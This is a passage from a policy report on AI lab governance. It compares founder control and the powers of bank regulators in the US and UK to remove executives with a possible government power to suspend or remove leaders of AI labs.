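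Seven years of founder control could be too long for an AI lab, because its models may change greatly in that time. Anthropic's founder share has no fixed end date. A lab could instead make founder control expire after two or three years unless its independent directors or trustees renewed it, and suspend it if an inquiry found that a founder had deceived the board. If the founders' votes passed to ordinary shareholders, impatient investors might end up controlling the lab in place of a reckless founder, so an independent body has to keep its power over the board after the founders lose theirs.

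### Removal by a regulator

Bank regulators in the US can remove executives whom their boards want to keep. Under federal law, the regulator must show that the executive broke the law, followed an unsafe practice or breached a duty to the bank. It must also show that this conduct harmed or was likely to harm the bank or its depositors, or that the executive gained from it. Finally, it must show that the executive was dishonest or showed a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. The executive can demand a hearing and then appeal in court, but the regulator can suspend them in the meantime if the bank or its depositors need protection. A final order normally bars the executive from the whole banking industry.

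GAO's *Financial Audit* (2026) includes figures from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks. When one of them is in trouble, the FDIC must approve its new directors and senior executives.

| FDIC action | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals and bans | 43 | 41 | 36 |
| Of which the person consented | 39 | 37 | 32 |
| Requests to appoint leaders at troubled banks | 61 | 81 | 65 |
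| Requests refused | 3 | 0 | 2 |

About 90% of the removals and bans were resolved by consent, and the remaining 12 were notices that the FDIC intended to act. Two other federal agencies supervise the rest of the country's banks and issue their own orders. Many orders concern people who have already left, so the figures do not show that regulators often force out successful chief executives. John Stumpf, for example, resigned as head of Wells Fargo in 2016 after a scandal over fake accounts, and accepted a ban from banking only in 2020.

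The UK also vets senior managers of banks and other financial firms before they start. Regulators check that candidates are honest and competent, and can later withdraw approval or ban them. The Financial Conduct Authority approved 6,252 of 6,780 applications for senior roles, or 92%, according to its *Theme 1* performance figures. Firms withdrew most of the rest, some probably because they expected a refusal, so the number of formal refusals understates the regulator's influence.

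Regulators can also influence a board before they use their formal powers. Jes Staley left as chief executive of Barclays in 2021 after regulators shared early findings about how he had described his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Two years later, the FCA announced its decision to ban him from senior financial roles.

The UK is now loosening its regime. A bill introduced in May 2026 would let firms notify the FCA of some senior appointments instead of waiting for approval, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that lawyers have warned this could let in unsuitable people. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) says that far fewer roles will need enhanced checks and that the proposals will support growth.

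### Should governments have this power over AI labs?

The best argument for giving a regulator similar power over AI labs is that it can prevent much of what makes a board's decision hard to sustain. A leader banned from the industry could not move to Microsoft with the staff or threaten to start a competitor. Employees and investors would gain little by punishing the board, since the directors could not reverse the ban. A regulator would also consider harm to the public, which shareholders have reason to ignore. It could also act at a company like SpaceX, where the board cannot remove the founder.

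Bank examiners have decades of failures to learn from and can compare a bank's loans and capital with fixed requirements, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether an AI lab's leader is being reckless. Most of the experts work for the labs, so a regulator that relied on them could end up protecting the leaders it was meant to supervise. Researchers could also move to countries where the ban did not apply.

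The most serious danger of giving a government the power to remove AI executives is political misuse. It could threaten to remove a leader who refused a military contract, or protect a reckless one who supported the president. In August 2025 President Trump publicly demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, and in November 2026 he urged Nvidia to take Jensen Huang back. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the US government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

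Courts can correct some abuses of the power to suspend a lab's leader, but the lab may lose staff and customers while the leader waits for a ruling. That power would be safer with an independent agency than with a minister or the president, particularly if the agency had to publish its evidence and persuade a judge within days to keep a suspension in force.

A power to approve every lab leader in advance would be easier to misuse than a power to remove leaders for proven misconduct, because an official could delay or refuse an appointment over vague doubts about a candidate's character. A government could start with the narrower power to remove executives who lie to safety inspectors or defy an order to halt a model. A court can judge whether an executive did either without deciding how likely a catastrophe is.
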